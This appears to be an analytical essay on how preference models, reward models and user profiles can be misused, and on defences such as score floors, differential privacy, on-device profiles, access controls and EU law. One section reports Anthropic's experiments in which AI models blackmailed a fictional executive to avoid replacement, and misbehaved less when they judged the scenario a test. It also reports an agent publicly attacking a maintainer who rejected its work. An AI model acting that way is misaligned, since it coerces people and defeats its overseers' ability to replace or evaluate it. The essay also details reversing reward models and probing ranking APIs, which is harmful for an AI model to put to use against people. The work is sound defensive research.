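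The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. If those demands clash, each country gets 1 instead of −3. The countries don't have to predict what their commissions will do or agree on who deserves the desert.

This works only if each country binds its commission on condition that the other does the same, since otherwise one could send an army against an unarmed opponent. It also assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way.

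Later research covers more situations. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes computer programs that can renegotiate when their original choices would lead to a wasteful conflict, replacing it with an outcome that is better for both. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, also let the parties pay each other. In their version of the game of chicken, this reduces each player's loss from a crash from 9 to 2 without making any other outcome worse for either player. In randomly generated games, payments made such improvements available much more often.

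Parties may still refuse an agreement that would help them all. In a research agenda on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that one side may demand more once conflict does less damage, or that the sides may insist on different versions of the agreement. Surrogate goals might work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. Human victims can't easily use surrogate goals because, as Baumann notes, people may find it hard to deliberately change what they care about.

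### Blackmail based on an inbox

The best-known experiments on blackmail by AI systems involved a fictional human victim. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported how 16 language models from several developers behaved when they managed email for an invented company. In the main blackmail scenario, each model had instructions to serve American interests. It then learned from emails that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had different goals.

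In a demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 read a short email exchange in which a woman told Kyle that she had found his tie under her bed, and he angrily told her never to write about such things to his work address. From this exchange, the model concluded in its written reasoning that he was married, that he wanted to keep the affair secret and that this offered leverage. It then sent him a veiled threat. Nobody had given this or the other models a score for what Kyle feared, or told them to look for his weaknesses.

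Anthropic ran each text-based version of the scenario 100 times per model. The table shows how often some of the models attempted blackmail, both in the main scenario and in a version where the model had no assigned goal and its replacement shared the company's aims.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
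| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, none of the models attempted blackmail, so access to the secret was not enough to cause it. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate in the main scenario from 96% to 37%.

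These results suggest that Yudkowsky's precaution isn't enough on its own. Even if developers left out every score for terrible outcomes, a model with ordinary knowledge of people could still work out from two emails which secret it could use to threaten someone. However, Anthropic had planted the affair in a small set of messages, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models would find a weakness in a real inbox.

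Critics have mostly objected to using the rates to infer how the models generally behave. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that elaborate fictional scenarios show that models can behave unethically but reveal little about how often they would do so in real use. Anthropic had refined the prompts to make blackmail more likely and closed off other options, for example by making the rest of the board unreachable. Anthropic reported that it knew of no such case in a real deployment.

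Anthropic also prompted Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was a test. The difference suggests that tests using artificial scenarios could underestimate the problem, although what a model writes may not reflect what determines its behaviour.

#### Later models

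The Jerusalem Post reports Anthropic's finding that its models, starting with Claude Haiku 4.5, have stopped attempting blackmail in this evaluation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the original behaviour largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats. When a model had to use software tools, it relied instead on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

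Their first remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, including the blackmail test, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

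A good score on the test can be misleading. Kutasov and colleagues say that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were the only released models trained on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never attempted blackmail, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than later models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and espionage scenarios with newer models from several developers and got refusals, or answers that ended partway through what looked like a refusal. It concludes that a real test now needs harder, less widely known scenarios.

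*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a case from outside the laboratory. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts, rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published an article attacking him personally, to pressure him into reversing the decision. An attack like this doesn't require a detailed model of the victim, because almost everyone dislikes public humiliation.

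## Designing preference models that say less about the worst outcomes

Developers can choose how finely a preference model ranks bad outcomes, which traits someone could read from a user embedding, and how much the system stores about each person. Most of these choices make only one or two hostile uses harder, and developers can't remove a language model's general knowledge that people fear humiliation.

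### A floor under the scores

The simplest change is to give all scores below a certain level the same value. The driving-test example has sympathetic, curt and insulting replies, and we can add a threat that is as likely as the others under the reference model. The insult scores −3 and the threat −6. A developer could raise every score below −1 to −1, so both would score −1.

With β = 1, reversed training on the original scores gives the insult a weight of exp(3), about 20, and the threat a weight of exp(6), about 403. The threat gets 95% of the probability that the two replies share, and the insult gets 5%. With the floor, each gets half.

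| Reply | Score | With floor | Normal training | Normal, with floor | Reversed training | Reversed, with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | 2 | 2 | 87.5% | 81.0% | 0.03% | 2.1% |
| Curt remark | 0 | 0 | 11.8% | 11.0% | 0.2% | 15.2% |
| Insult | −3 | −1 | 0.6% | 4.0% | 4.7% | 41.4% |
| Threat | −6 | −1 | 0.03% | 4.0% | 95.0% | 41.4% |

The new scores still show that the threat and the insult are both bad, but not that the threat is worse. With reversed training, the model chooses one of them 83% of the time. This scoring is a numerical version of Yudkowsky's proposal to give death and everything worse the same label.

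The floor also raises the threat's frequency under normal training from 0.03% to 4%. A weaker KL penalty reverses most of this increase. At β = 0.1, the sympathetic reply's three-point lead multiplies its odds over the threat by exp(30), or about ten trillion.

That calculation assumes that training reaches its optimum. In practice, a chatbot has to improve step by step, and sometimes all its drafts are bad. If someone asks how to poison a neighbour, one draft might offer vague hints and another a full recipe. Safety training should push the chatbot toward the vaguer draft, but a floor could give both the same score. Christian and colleagues were concerned that reward models may already distinguish too little between bad answers, and a floor would make this worse.

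Published transformations tend to flatten the other end of the scale. Wang and colleagues replace each score r with

log(sigmoid(r − reference))

where the reference is the score of an acceptable answer to the same prompt. Far above the reference, the sigmoid is almost 1 and its logarithm almost 0, so further improvement hardly counts. Far below it, the sigmoid is close to exp(r − reference), so the logarithm is close to r − reference and the differences between bad answers survive. With a reference of 0, the insult's −3 becomes −3.05 and the threat's −6 stays at −6.00. Reversed training still favours the threat by 95 to 5.

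Wang and colleagues derived the formula from a probabilistic argument, but it also helps in practice by concentrating training on poor answers. Their chatbots gave fewer very low-scoring answers than chatbots trained on the raw scores to about the same KL distance, an advantage that a floor removes.

The protection also depends on where in the code a sign error occurs. If a bug reverses the scores before the floor is applied, the insult scores 3 and the threat scores 6. Both scores are above the floor, so it doesn't change them, but the log-sigmoid formula would make them nearly equal. The table shows the threat's share of the two responses' combined probability after reversed training.

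| Transformation | Sign error after it | Sign error before it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| Floor at −1 | 50% | 95% |
| Log-sigmoid, reference 0 | 95% | 51% |
| Limits at −1 and 1 | 50% | 50% |

Limiting scores at both ends works in either case, but it also removes distinctions among good answers, and the limits have to be narrow. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a reward model that limits scores to between −5 and 5. In this example, those limits would reduce the threat's share only to 88%.

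Another weakness of a fixed floor is that each prompt's scores include an undetermined constant, which could put even the cruellest reply far above −1. When Wang and colleagues tried their formula with a fixed reference of 0, the chatbot did worse than with the raw scores. So a workable floor would need a separate reference for each prompt. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference, and a floor could be set a fixed distance below the score of such a refusal.

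A floor mainly protects against accidental reversal. If it is a separate line of code, someone who steals the weights can delete it. The developer could instead train a new model on the altered scores and destroy the old one, but an attacker could still teach the new model the missing distinctions. Puri and Prakash needed only 1,000 pairs to overturn a reward model's judgment of advice.

The floor also makes it harder to learn from the model which of two terrible outcomes is worse. It doesn't protect against a fraudster who practises on the model or uses it as built, because both uses depend on high scores.

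### Removing traits from user embeddings

With a user embedding, the main concern is what someone can infer from the numbers. One defence is to train the recommender against a classifier that guesses a trait such as gender. Li and colleagues give the standard objective, which amounts to:

recommendation error − λ × classifier's error

Training adjusts the recommender to minimize this quantity, so it has to predict clicks well while leaving the classifier unable to guess the trait. At the same time, training adjusts the classifier to maximize the quantity, which means reducing the classifier's error. The number λ sets how much recommendation quality the developer will give up.

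Programmers usually implement this by reversing the sign of the classifier's training signal before it reaches the embeddings. Here the reversal protects people, because if a bug removed it, training would make gender easier to infer.

Even with the right sign, the method can backfire. Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, applied it to several recommenders and then trained new classifiers on the embeddings. On listening data from the music service Last.fm, the new classifiers' balanced accuracy at predicting gender rose from 72% to 98% for one recommender. The paper describes this kind of training as unstable. Another possible reason is that an embedding that makes one classifier reliably wrong still contains information about the trait, because a new classifier can learn to give the opposite answer. Li and colleagues' version stops adjusting a user's embedding to fool the classifier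 whenever the classifier guesses that user's trait wrongly, which should reduce the problem.

RAID, the method that Feng and colleagues propose, needs no opposing classifier. It minimises

recommendation error + η × distance between each group's embeddings and a common centre

where η sets the weight of the second part. The distance measures how far one group's embeddings would have to move to match the centre, which is itself a spread of points. If men's and women's embeddings have the same distribution, no classifier can do better than guessing. Training first fits the recommender normally, then repeatedly calculates the centre and pulls the groups toward it. The centre stays closer to the larger group, so that fewer people's embeddings change a lot, and a penalty stops it from becoming so compact that everyone looks alike.

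On MovieLens 1M, RAID cut the balanced accuracy of gender predictions to 50%, no better than guessing, from about 75% for two of the three recommenders and from 70% for the third. Feng and colleagues also tried neural networks with more layers, which can find more complex patterns.

| Layers in the classifier | No defence | Training against a classifier | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 52% | 45% |
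| 2 | 75% | 61% | 47% |
| 3 | 75% | 64% | 50% |
| 4 | 74% | 63% | 50% |

Under the older defence, deeper classifiers still predicted gender with roughly half of the advantage over guessing that they had without a defence. If the test had used only the simplest classifier, the defence would have seemed to remove nearly all the information about gender.

RAID protected gender much better, though one result is ambiguous. A different type of classifier, a support vector machine, scored only 41% against it. The paper treats lower scores as better protection, but reversing every answer from that classifier would give the right gender 59% of the time. The low score could mean that some information about gender remained, or it could be an artefact of how the test divided users into groups. On Last.fm, one recommender still leaked gender after RAID, with a classifier score of 64%.

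RAID lowered ranking quality by about 6% on average across all the datasets, compared with 15% for training against a classifier. The loss was sometimes larger. When RAID hid gender on MovieLens, one recommender placed the film held back for testing in a user's top ten 8.9% of the time, down from 10.4%.

Hiding gender this way requires a developer to first collect that sensitive information from some users. Each additional trait needs its own term in the objective and its own labels, and few companies have labels for traits such as fear of failure.

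Removing traits from a preference model makes it harder to query the model about those traits, but not about others. The recommender can still predict clicks nearly as well, so it would probably rank bonus offers about as high for a gambler as before. Removing age from Epsilon's data might have made its model worse at singling out older people, but the model would still have selected people who were likely to pay.

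### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, apply it to reward models. The definition compares two datasets that differ in a single record. For every set of possible results E,

P(E with the first dataset) ≤ exp(ε) × P(E with the second dataset) + δ

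Smaller values of ε give stronger protection. At ε = 0.5, changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.65, and at ε = 2 by at most about 7.4. δ is a small allowance for failure, which Cho and Sun set to one in 100,000 in their experiments.

Cho and Sun give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer with early-onset Parkinson's disease who asks a chatbot about changing medication. Many earlier methods protect only the choice between the chatbot's two answers. That may be enough for a paid labeller, but the engineer's question contains the diagnosis. They therefore protect the whole record, including the question and both answers.

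The method caps each record's influence on every training step and adds random noise, but only when training the reward model. The reward model then chooses among answers written by an ordinary chatbot. This second stage needs no extra noise because any calculation that uses the private model without going back to the data has the same privacy guarantee, a rule called post-processing.

Negating the score is such a calculation. The reversed reward model would protect the engineer's record exactly as well as the original, but it would rank the cruellest replies first.

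Cho and Sun trained a reward model on 32,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. It agreed with people's choices on new pairs 58.9% of the time at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at the looser privacy limit of ε = 2. Two methods that added noise while training the chatbot itself reached 52% to 53%, barely better than guessing. Loosening the privacy limit helped so little that Cho and Sun suspect their simple design, which trained only the final layer, reduced accuracy more than the noise did.

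*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* gives some idea of how much privacy protection lowers performance. Its private method had a win rate of 53% at ε = 0.1 and 61% at ε = 2, while a chatbot trained by direct preference optimisation without privacy reached 70%. The training methods also differed, so privacy may not explain the whole gap.

The noise added for privacy also makes a reversed model less accurate, but this effect shrinks as the dataset grows. In Cho and Sun's analysis, the error from limited data is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, and the extra error from privacy is proportional to 1/(n²ε²). With ε fixed, ten times as much data cuts the error from limited data by a factor of 10 and the error from privacy by a factor of 100. A large developer can therefore protect contributors with little loss of accuracy, but the finished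 model will be almost as useful to someone who reverses it as a model trained without noise.

The guarantee applies to each record separately, so it can be weaker for a person who contributed several. If the engineer contributed 20 comparisons at ε = 0.5, the limits could multiply to exp(10), or about 22,000, which is too high to give much protection. A developer can avoid this by treating everything from one person as a single record, but that requires more noise.

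The guarantee also does not cover information supplied after training. Salha-Galvan and Xu point out that a differentially private model can still be part of a system that exposes its users through profiles, memories or connected tools. The engineer's assistant could retrieve the diagnosis from its memory and send it to a pharmacy's chatbot, even if the training data stayed private.

Differential privacy is meant to preserve general patterns, and these can be used against people who never contributed any data. A differentially private version of Epsilon's model could still have learned that people who answer charity appeals tend to pay for false prizes. It could then have picked out a widow whose records played no part in training.

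Adding noise suits user embeddings poorly, because each embedding describes one person and noise that hides the person also hides their tastes. When Feng and colleagues tested one such defence, ranking quality fell by 59% on average, while the classifiers' balanced accuracy fell by only 19%.

Differential privacy therefore makes it harder to learn from a trained model what a particular contributor said. It doesn't protect against the other three hostile uses.

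### Keeping the profile on the user's device

An assistant needs some personal information when it answers, but the company that runs the large language model may not need to see it. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (Salemi, 2026) tested a method that divides the work between a large model on a server and a small one on the user's device.

The large model receives only the question and drafts ten words or word fragments. The small model, which has access to the profile, checks them in order. If it assigns one less than 5% of the probability it assigns to its own first choice, it substitutes that choice and discards the rest of the draft. The large model then continues from the corrected text. A filter removes items such as phone numbers and dates of birth before the text returns to the server.

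The answers scored 90% to 96% as high as those from a large model with the full profile, but a large model without any profile already scored fairly well. With one family of models, the average score was 0.424 without the profile, 0.462 with the divided method and 0.492 with the full profile on the server, so the divided method kept about 56% of the improvement from personalisation. With a second family, it kept 43%.

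Salemi then had a language model act as a prying server operator in two tests. In one, it tried to pick the user's profile out of five. In the other, it chose among five possible values of a trait, such as the user's religion, occupation or political leaning.

| What the operator sees | Picks the right profile | Infers the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% |
| A question, with no personalisation | 22.5% | 55% |
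| A question and the divided method's answer | 24% | 58.5% |

An operator with the full profile inferred the trait every time. Each test used 200 questions, so the additional leakage from the divided method was three more correct profiles and seven more correct traits. Those numbers are too small to measure the leakage precisely, but it appears modest.

The question itself revealed much more, raising the success rate for traits from 20% to 55%, and rewording it made little difference. The profile test was also deliberately hard, because the five profiles were similar. When Salemi used randomly chosen alternatives, the operator could identify the right person from the question almost every time. A company that keeps a year of someone's questions would have far more information than a single question provides.

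Moving the profile from the server to the user's device makes more systematic misuse by a company harder. Salemi notes that a company with a copy of a profile, even a disguised one, can ask it anything without the user's involvement. The company could also test its sales messages on the profile. But on-device storage doesn't stop a jealous partner who picks up the unlocked device, or a caterer who works out a user's diet from what the assistant orders.

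Running a preference model on a person's own device may not hinder the use it was built for. A bookmaker's app could run its propensity model on a customer's phone and offer him a bonus bet when he was most likely to accept it. He would still lose money even though his betting history never left the phone.

When devices help train a shared recommender, the updates they send to the server can also reveal users' traits. Li and colleagues note that training against a classifier creates a new leak, because the updates can reveal the trait the company is trying to hide. Their method adds randomness to the classifier to obscure that trait.

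Salemi's method is also slow. An answer took about 24 seconds on average on data-centre hardware, including five seconds for the small model. The experiments used open models because the commercial models' interfaces couldn't resume an answer from the middle.

### Storing less

A company can also avoid holding some of the information. Salha-Galvan and Xu recommend asking whether a system needs to access or retain personal data at all. A travel assistant, for example, needs to know where someone wants to go and what kind of hotel they like, but it doesn't need unrelated medical information or a long history of conversations.

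The most obvious way to store less is to delete data sooner. If a bookmaker erased betting records after 90 days, someone who stole its database in July would find no bets by a customer who had quit in March. The bookmaker would also have to retrain or recompute its models, since an old user embedding can reveal a habit after the records behind it are deleted.

Deletion may protect people less than the amount of deleted data suggests. Park and colleagues' simulations lost little accuracy when most of each interview transcript was removed, and Han and colleagues needed only seven ratings from each smoker. A short history can be enough for an attacker to practise on, especially if it covers the subject the attacker cares about.

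Deleting records early can also harm the customer. Suppose a man's monthly losses climb from 100 to 900 over a year. A bookmaker that keeps only the last three months might see losses of 800, 850 and 900, which look fairly steady. It could also keep a warning that his losses have risen sharply, but then anyone who obtained it would know he was vulnerable.

Keeping a separate profile for each task limits how much someone can learn from any one profile. An assistant might store travel preferences apart from notes about work and health, so that a hotel's booking system could never extract a user's fear of failure. But tasks overlap. An assistant choosing a restaurant may need to know about a peanut allergy, which is medical information. It could pass on "no peanuts" without the rest of the medical history, but a developer would have to anticipate many such cases.

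A system can reveal even less by storing a person's group instead of an individual profile. Among the Swiss train travellers, separate weights for three groups matched people's choices slightly better than one set for everybody. A railway could therefore get some benefit from personalisation by recording only whether a passenger cares most about comfort, time or cost. A thief who learned that a passenger was in the comfort group would know little about that person, and reversing the group's preferences would reveal only what its members tend to avoid.

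Modelling groups instead of individuals makes questioning, reversal and practising less precise against any one person. It offers much less protection against use as built, because a company can make money from a group without knowing much about each member. The choice of groups also matters. A category such as "bets again after a large loss" might contain 50,000 people and no personal details about any of them, but someone selling high-interest loans could still use it as a ready-made mailing list.

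## Controlling who can hold, query and reuse preference models

The harm someone can do with a preference model depends partly on their access to it. Someone who has the weights can copy and alter the model in private. Misuse is much harder for someone who sees only the choices an assistant makes with the model, such as what it orders for lunch.

### Five levels of access

The table shows which hostile uses each level of access allows, and whether the model's owner can later take that access away.

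| Access | Reversal | Questioning | Practising | Use as built | Can the owner withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Yes | Yes | Unlimited | Yes | No |
| Private weights | Yes | Yes | Unlimited | Yes | Only by deleting every copy |
| Raw scores by query | By picking the lowest score | Yes | Up to the query limit | Yes | Yes, except for saved answers |
| Rankings by query | By picking last place | Partly | Up to the query limit | Yes | Yes, except for saved answers |
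| Personalised behaviour | Hardly | By inference | Slowly | Hardly | Yes, except for what the observer has learned |

A publisher can take a model off a website, but anyone who has downloaded it can keep using it. A private model is easier to control because fewer people have its weights. A court can order a former employee to delete a stolen copy, but proving that no other copy exists would be difficult.

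An outsider who sees raw scores can use a preference model in reverse without changing its code, by submitting a hundred messages and using the one with the lowest score. They can also train their own model to imitate the scores. OpenAI trained its 2019 reward model on about 5,000 choices, and a score carries more information than a choice, so a few thousand scored answers might be enough for a rough copy on a narrow task. The copy would still work if the owner closed the outsider's account.

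Returning only the top choice offers limited protection. Suppose a fraudster has 1,000 messages, and the system accepts ten at a time and returns the best. Each query eliminates nine messages, so the fraudster can find the overall winner in 111 queries.

This restriction does more to hide the worst message, because the nine lowest-ranked messages can never win a list of ten, so the fraudster can't tell which of them is last. But if the model scored gibberish even lower, the fraudster could get around the restriction by submitting two cruel messages with eight strings of gibberish and seeing which message won. At least one of the models that Christian and colleagues tested did score gibberish lower.

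At the last level, the observer sees only what an assistant does for its user. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which condensing an assistant's memories into key facts cut the extraction of planted secret strings by 64% to 76%, with almost no loss of personalisation. Condensing hides the user's original words, but the assistant still acts on their meaning, which was enough for UMPeek to infer facts about the user.

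### The case for publishing reward models

Research in this field depends heavily on open weights. Because developers had published the weights of ten models, Christian and colleagues could score every word in the models' vocabularies, and they found that some models gave very low scores to the names of minorities. A company that sold access only to its model's top choices could have kept the same flaw hidden for years.

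Publishing these models also helps small developers compete. The two reward models in Puri and Prakash's experiment were trained on 26 million curated comparisons, which few universities or startups could collect. Without open models, most of them would have to buy scores from a larger company and accept its judgment of what counts as a good answer.

The main argument against publication is that a publisher who later discovers a dangerous use can't recall the files. Someone could also corrupt a popular model with a small set of mislabelled pairs and upload it again under a similar name.

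I think the benefits of releasing a reward model that represents a crowd usually outweigh the risk. Its lowest scores are a poor guide to what hurts people, and people may be able to infer much of a developer's reward model from its published chatbot anyway. The case for releasing a model of one person is weaker, because outsiders learn little of general interest from auditing it, and its subject can't change their fears after a leak the way they would change a password.

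### Checking a downloaded model

A publisher can protect users from altered copies of a model by signing the model's files. Software first computes a hash, a short string that changes if even one number in the file changes. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is the one the publisher signed.

A signature would expose a corrupted copy from an impostor, but a publisher can also sign a model it trained on bad data. The signature also covers only the signed files. The 2019 bug at OpenAI was in the training code, so signing the reward model would not have stopped the system from generating obscene text that night.

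Behavioural tests can catch some problems that signatures miss. Testing either of Puri and Prakash's corrupted Llama-based models on ten random pairs of sound and harmful advice would almost certainly have exposed the corruption.

The choice of test questions matters more than the number. On open-ended questions, the model trained on bad medical advice preferred the harmful answer in 69% of pairs about trouble with a husband but only 1% of pairs about what to do as ruler of the world. A developer who tested only the second kind would probably have approved the model. The developer should also keep some test pairs secret, since an attacker could train a corrupted model to pass the public ones.

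A much simpler test would be enough to catch an accidental reversal. Before a long training run, the developer can score one kind answer and one cruel answer and confirm that the kind one scores higher. The test has to use the final number that training will maximise, because later code could flip the sign of an earlier score.

### Limits on queries

A rate limit caps how many queries one account can make. It seriously hinders anyone trying to train a chatbot on a reversed score, because that can take a very large number of scored answers, but it does less to stop someone who needs only one good message.

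In the earlier example of an attacker testing messages on a rough simulation, the message that scored best out of 1,000 was in reality about 1 standard deviation better than average. With 100 messages, the advantage is about 0.75, and with ten it is still 0.46. So a limit that cuts the number of attempts by 99% removes only about half of the attacker's advantage.

Logging queries lets the model's owner look for suspicious patterns, such as hundreds of slightly different requests for money scored against one pensioner's profile. Honest marketers also test variations of a message, so someone has to read the messages as well as count them. The log is also a record of what people asked about each other, so it needs protection too.

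A more ambitious control tracks how much a series of answers reveals, but this added little to Li and colleagues' strongest defence. The comparison with an unpersonalised choice mattered more and also kept the assistant useful. Removing it cut the assistant's score on multiple-choice tasks from 0.42 to 0.17, because the defence then withheld useful answers without checking whether they revealed anything.

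Keeping a separate count for each requester can also miss what several requesters learn together. A caterer may infer a user's diet and a hotel may infer a bad back without either exceeding its limit. If they share a parent company, that company has both facts. An assistant could keep one count for all requesters, but an honest florist might then get a worse answer because the caterer had asked too many questions.

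### Controls on the owner

Restricted access to the weights, rate limits and query logs don't stop the company that owns the model, because it holds the weights, sets the limits and keeps the logs. A bookmaker can score all its customers overnight to find out which ones will accept a bonus bet. An engineer who objects to the job can't appeal to the rate limit, because the company can remove it.

The controls that can restrain a preference model's owner apply to its staff and its contracts. Separation of duties means no one person can both propose and approve a risky use. For example, a bookmaker's marketing team could request a list of customers, and a safety team that earns no bonus from betting could decide which customers to remove.

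A purpose limit restricts what the company may do with data it already has. Suppose the bookmaker wants to stop sending offers to customers who are losing control, so it estimates which customers those are. The marketing software should receive only an instruction to leave a customer out. If it receives the estimates, someone could sort customers by them to find those most likely to chase their losses.

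Vetting applies to outsiders who want to buy the model or its predictions, while outside auditors check whether the company follows its own rules. Auditors need the raw logs and the actual lists sent out, because a written policy doesn't show who received the bonus bets.

### Epsilon's duties after the fraud case

Epsilon sold lists to mail fraudsters. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) suspended the criminal case against the company on condition that it adopt several of these controls.

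Vetting can fail even when staff notice warning signs, as an episode in the agreement shows. In April 2017 a new client asked for names for a sweepstakes mailing. An employee pointed out that the client used Gmail addresses, gave a private mailbox as its address and had registered its name within the past sixty days, yet claimed more than 178,000 customers. The employee told a colleague to "keep them on a short (receivables) leash" so that Epsilon wouldn't lose much money if the client got shut down. The unit sold the client 5,000 names and later arranged for it to receive another 24,000.

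The employees' pay depended on their sales, but their unit brought in only about 1% of Epsilon's revenue. An executive whose pay didn't depend on that unit would have had little reason to keep such a client.

The agreement gave oversight to one or more senior executives with enough independence from management to act on what they found. Epsilon also had to check clients against public sources, including the websites of federal enforcement agencies, and review the letters clients planned to send. Where practicable, it had to verify that a client had mailed the letter it had submitted for review. Checking the letters is sensible because a charity and a fraudster might want nearly the same list of people and differ only in what they send them.

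Other duties covered staff training, confidential reporting of concerns, discipline, yearly reviews and the vetting of companies that Epsilon acquired. Anyone who bought a material part of Epsilon's business during the term had to take on the same obligations, which removes one way to avoid the restrictions on a model.

The enforcement terms were weaker. Epsilon had to vet clients and letters only where doing so was "reasonable, practicable, and appropriate". The government decided an independent monitor was unnecessary, and Epsilon's own progress reports were to stay confidential. The government could demand $10,000 a day if Epsilon carried out a measure badly, but Epsilon would owe nothing if it fixed the problem within thirty days of the demand. Thirty months of these payments would total about $9 million, compared with the $150 million Epsilon had already agreed to pay. The government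 could also revive the prosecution if Epsilon broke the agreement, which was the stronger threat.

The court approved the deferral on January 27, 2021, according to the Department of Justice. The agreement lasted thirty months and could be extended by six, so these duties expired by early 2024 at the latest.

In November 2014 a court barred one of Epsilon's clients, a fake psychic scheme, from mail fraud. In February 2016 Epsilon employees used that client's data in a model for other fraudulent clients. The compliance measures would make it harder to sell to such clients, but they don't require Epsilon to delete the victims' payment records or any model trained on them.

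The consumer opt-out is also limited by existing law. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement describes a procedure for people to ask Epsilon not to sell their information, but the agreement requires one only "to the extent required by" applicable law. In 2021, most Americans had no general legal right to opt out of such sales.

### Access to simulated people

Park and colleagues wanted other researchers to use their simulations of real Americans, but the simulations were built from interviews that covered private matters, including experiences of arrest.

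The access plan that Park and colleagues published with the original study covers what a researcher may ask, how detailed the answers are, and who may ask. It offers two kinds of access.

| | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Academic researchers who sign a usage agreement | Researchers with individual approval |
| Questions | Fixed surveys and experiments | The researcher's own questions |
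| Answers | Totals and averages for groups | Answers from individual simulations |
| Extra conditions | Review of any proposed new question | A statement of the purpose and possible harm to participants |

Under the plan, Stanford would run the simulations on its own server, keep a log of how people used them and tighten access if necessary. Researchers would never receive the full interviews. The plan's worst case is that someone manipulates a simulation into making a defamatory statement and attributes the statement to the real participant.

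Open questions are riskier than fixed ones because a simulation may repeat what its subject said. Park and colleagues found that the interviews directly contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and provided a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Someone free to write their own questions could search for details that identify a person.

Group averages can also expose an individual if a researcher can choose the group. Suppose 21 of 41 simulated people say they have broken a particular law. The researcher asks again about the same group without one retired vet from Ohio, and the answer is 20 of 40. The vet's simulation must have said yes. A minimum group size wouldn't prevent this, because both groups are large. The server would have to refuse groups that overlap too closely, or add noise to the totals.

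The revised study describes a somewhat different arrangement. Anyone can download the code and the overall results. Researchers can apply for participants' answers to the fixed surveys, with names removed, and for each simulation's answers. The interviews and the simulations built from them remain unreleased.

Three of the study's researchers have since founded a company that simulates human behaviour, and others hold shares in it or have founded a similar one. Stanford keeps the data, and the participants' consent allows only academic use, so the people who could profit most from the interviews don't have sole control of them. This protects the participants but no one else, because the published code lets people build simulations from their own interviews or other data.

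### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Voluntary rules depend on the owner's goodwill. Among legal rules, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to banning hostile use directly. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

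A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. This can cover a propensity model used for its intended purpose. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give the example of an algorithm that targets adverts for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in dire financial need.

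Both bans apply to selling a system as well as using it, even if the system is published under an open licence. But they depend on a harmful technique or effect, so a company may hold a model that ranks customers by how easily they give in, as long as it doesn't sell or use the model in a prohibited way. It is also unclear whether problem gamblers count as vulnerable, because addiction isn't on the list of vulnerabilities and may not qualify as a disability or a social situation.

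The bans have applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, authorities have been able to impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement started slowly, partly because several member states missed the deadline for naming the responsible authorities. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned deadlines and duties for other kinds of AI system and would not change these two bans.

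### Limits on targeted advertising

Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from showing adverts based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation. Article 28 forbids adverts based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a child. The Act also requires very large platforms to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling.

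These advertising rules restrict one use of a model but don't require anyone to delete it. A platform that can't use a health inference to choose an advert may still use it to rank posts, subject to other laws. The rules also don't cover a bookmaker's own emails or a fraudster's letters.

The European Commission has had some success enforcing the Digital Services Act's limits on profiling for advertising. In 2024 it asked LinkedIn whether advertisers could target people by their membership of groups, which can reveal religion or politics, and LinkedIn removed the option across the EU. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges and a lack of transparency, not for profiling.

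### Data protection law and inferred traits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates more of what a company does internally. It defines profiling to include the automated prediction of someone's "personal preferences", behaviour or interests, so it covers a user embedding or an assistant's notes about an identifiable person. A company needs a legal basis for the profile and must respect limits on what it uses the profile for. If a customer objects to direct marketing, the company must stop profiling them for it.

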